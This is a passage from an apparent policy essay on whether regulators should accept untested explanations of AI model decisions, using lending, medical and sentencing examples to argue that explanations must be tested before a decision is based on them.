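Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which regulators require explanations to be faithful a certain proportion of the time or in certain kinds of case. This makes sense for validated methods. But nobody can calculate the remaining risk for an unverified explanation, so it can't meet any such limit. Regulators could accept one under this rule only where a mistake matters so little that no evidence is needed.

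Regulators should be careful about calling a decision low-stakes. In lending, for example, one wrong reason in a letter about a small loan may do little harm, but a bank that sends the same wrong reason to 100,000 people could do a great deal. A single test of the method that generates the reasons would cost very little per letter.

Some high-stakes decisions can't wait for an explanation to be tested. If a patient is struggling to breathe, a doctor may have to treat him before anyone can find out what the heat map on his scan means. She can act on her examination and on evidence that the tool's diagnoses are accurate for similar patients, without claiming to know why the tool flagged this scan.

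The most workable policy combines the rule about leads with the burden of proof. Anyone could use an untested explanation to decide what to check, but they would have to test it before basing a decision on it. People without access to the model could require whoever controls it to run the test. If testing is impossible, a judge can disregard the explanation when sentencing, and a doctor can rely on other evidence. A lender has fewer options, because it must give accurate reasons whenever it refuses credit. If it can't test the reasons its software supplies, it shouldn't use that model to refuse credit.
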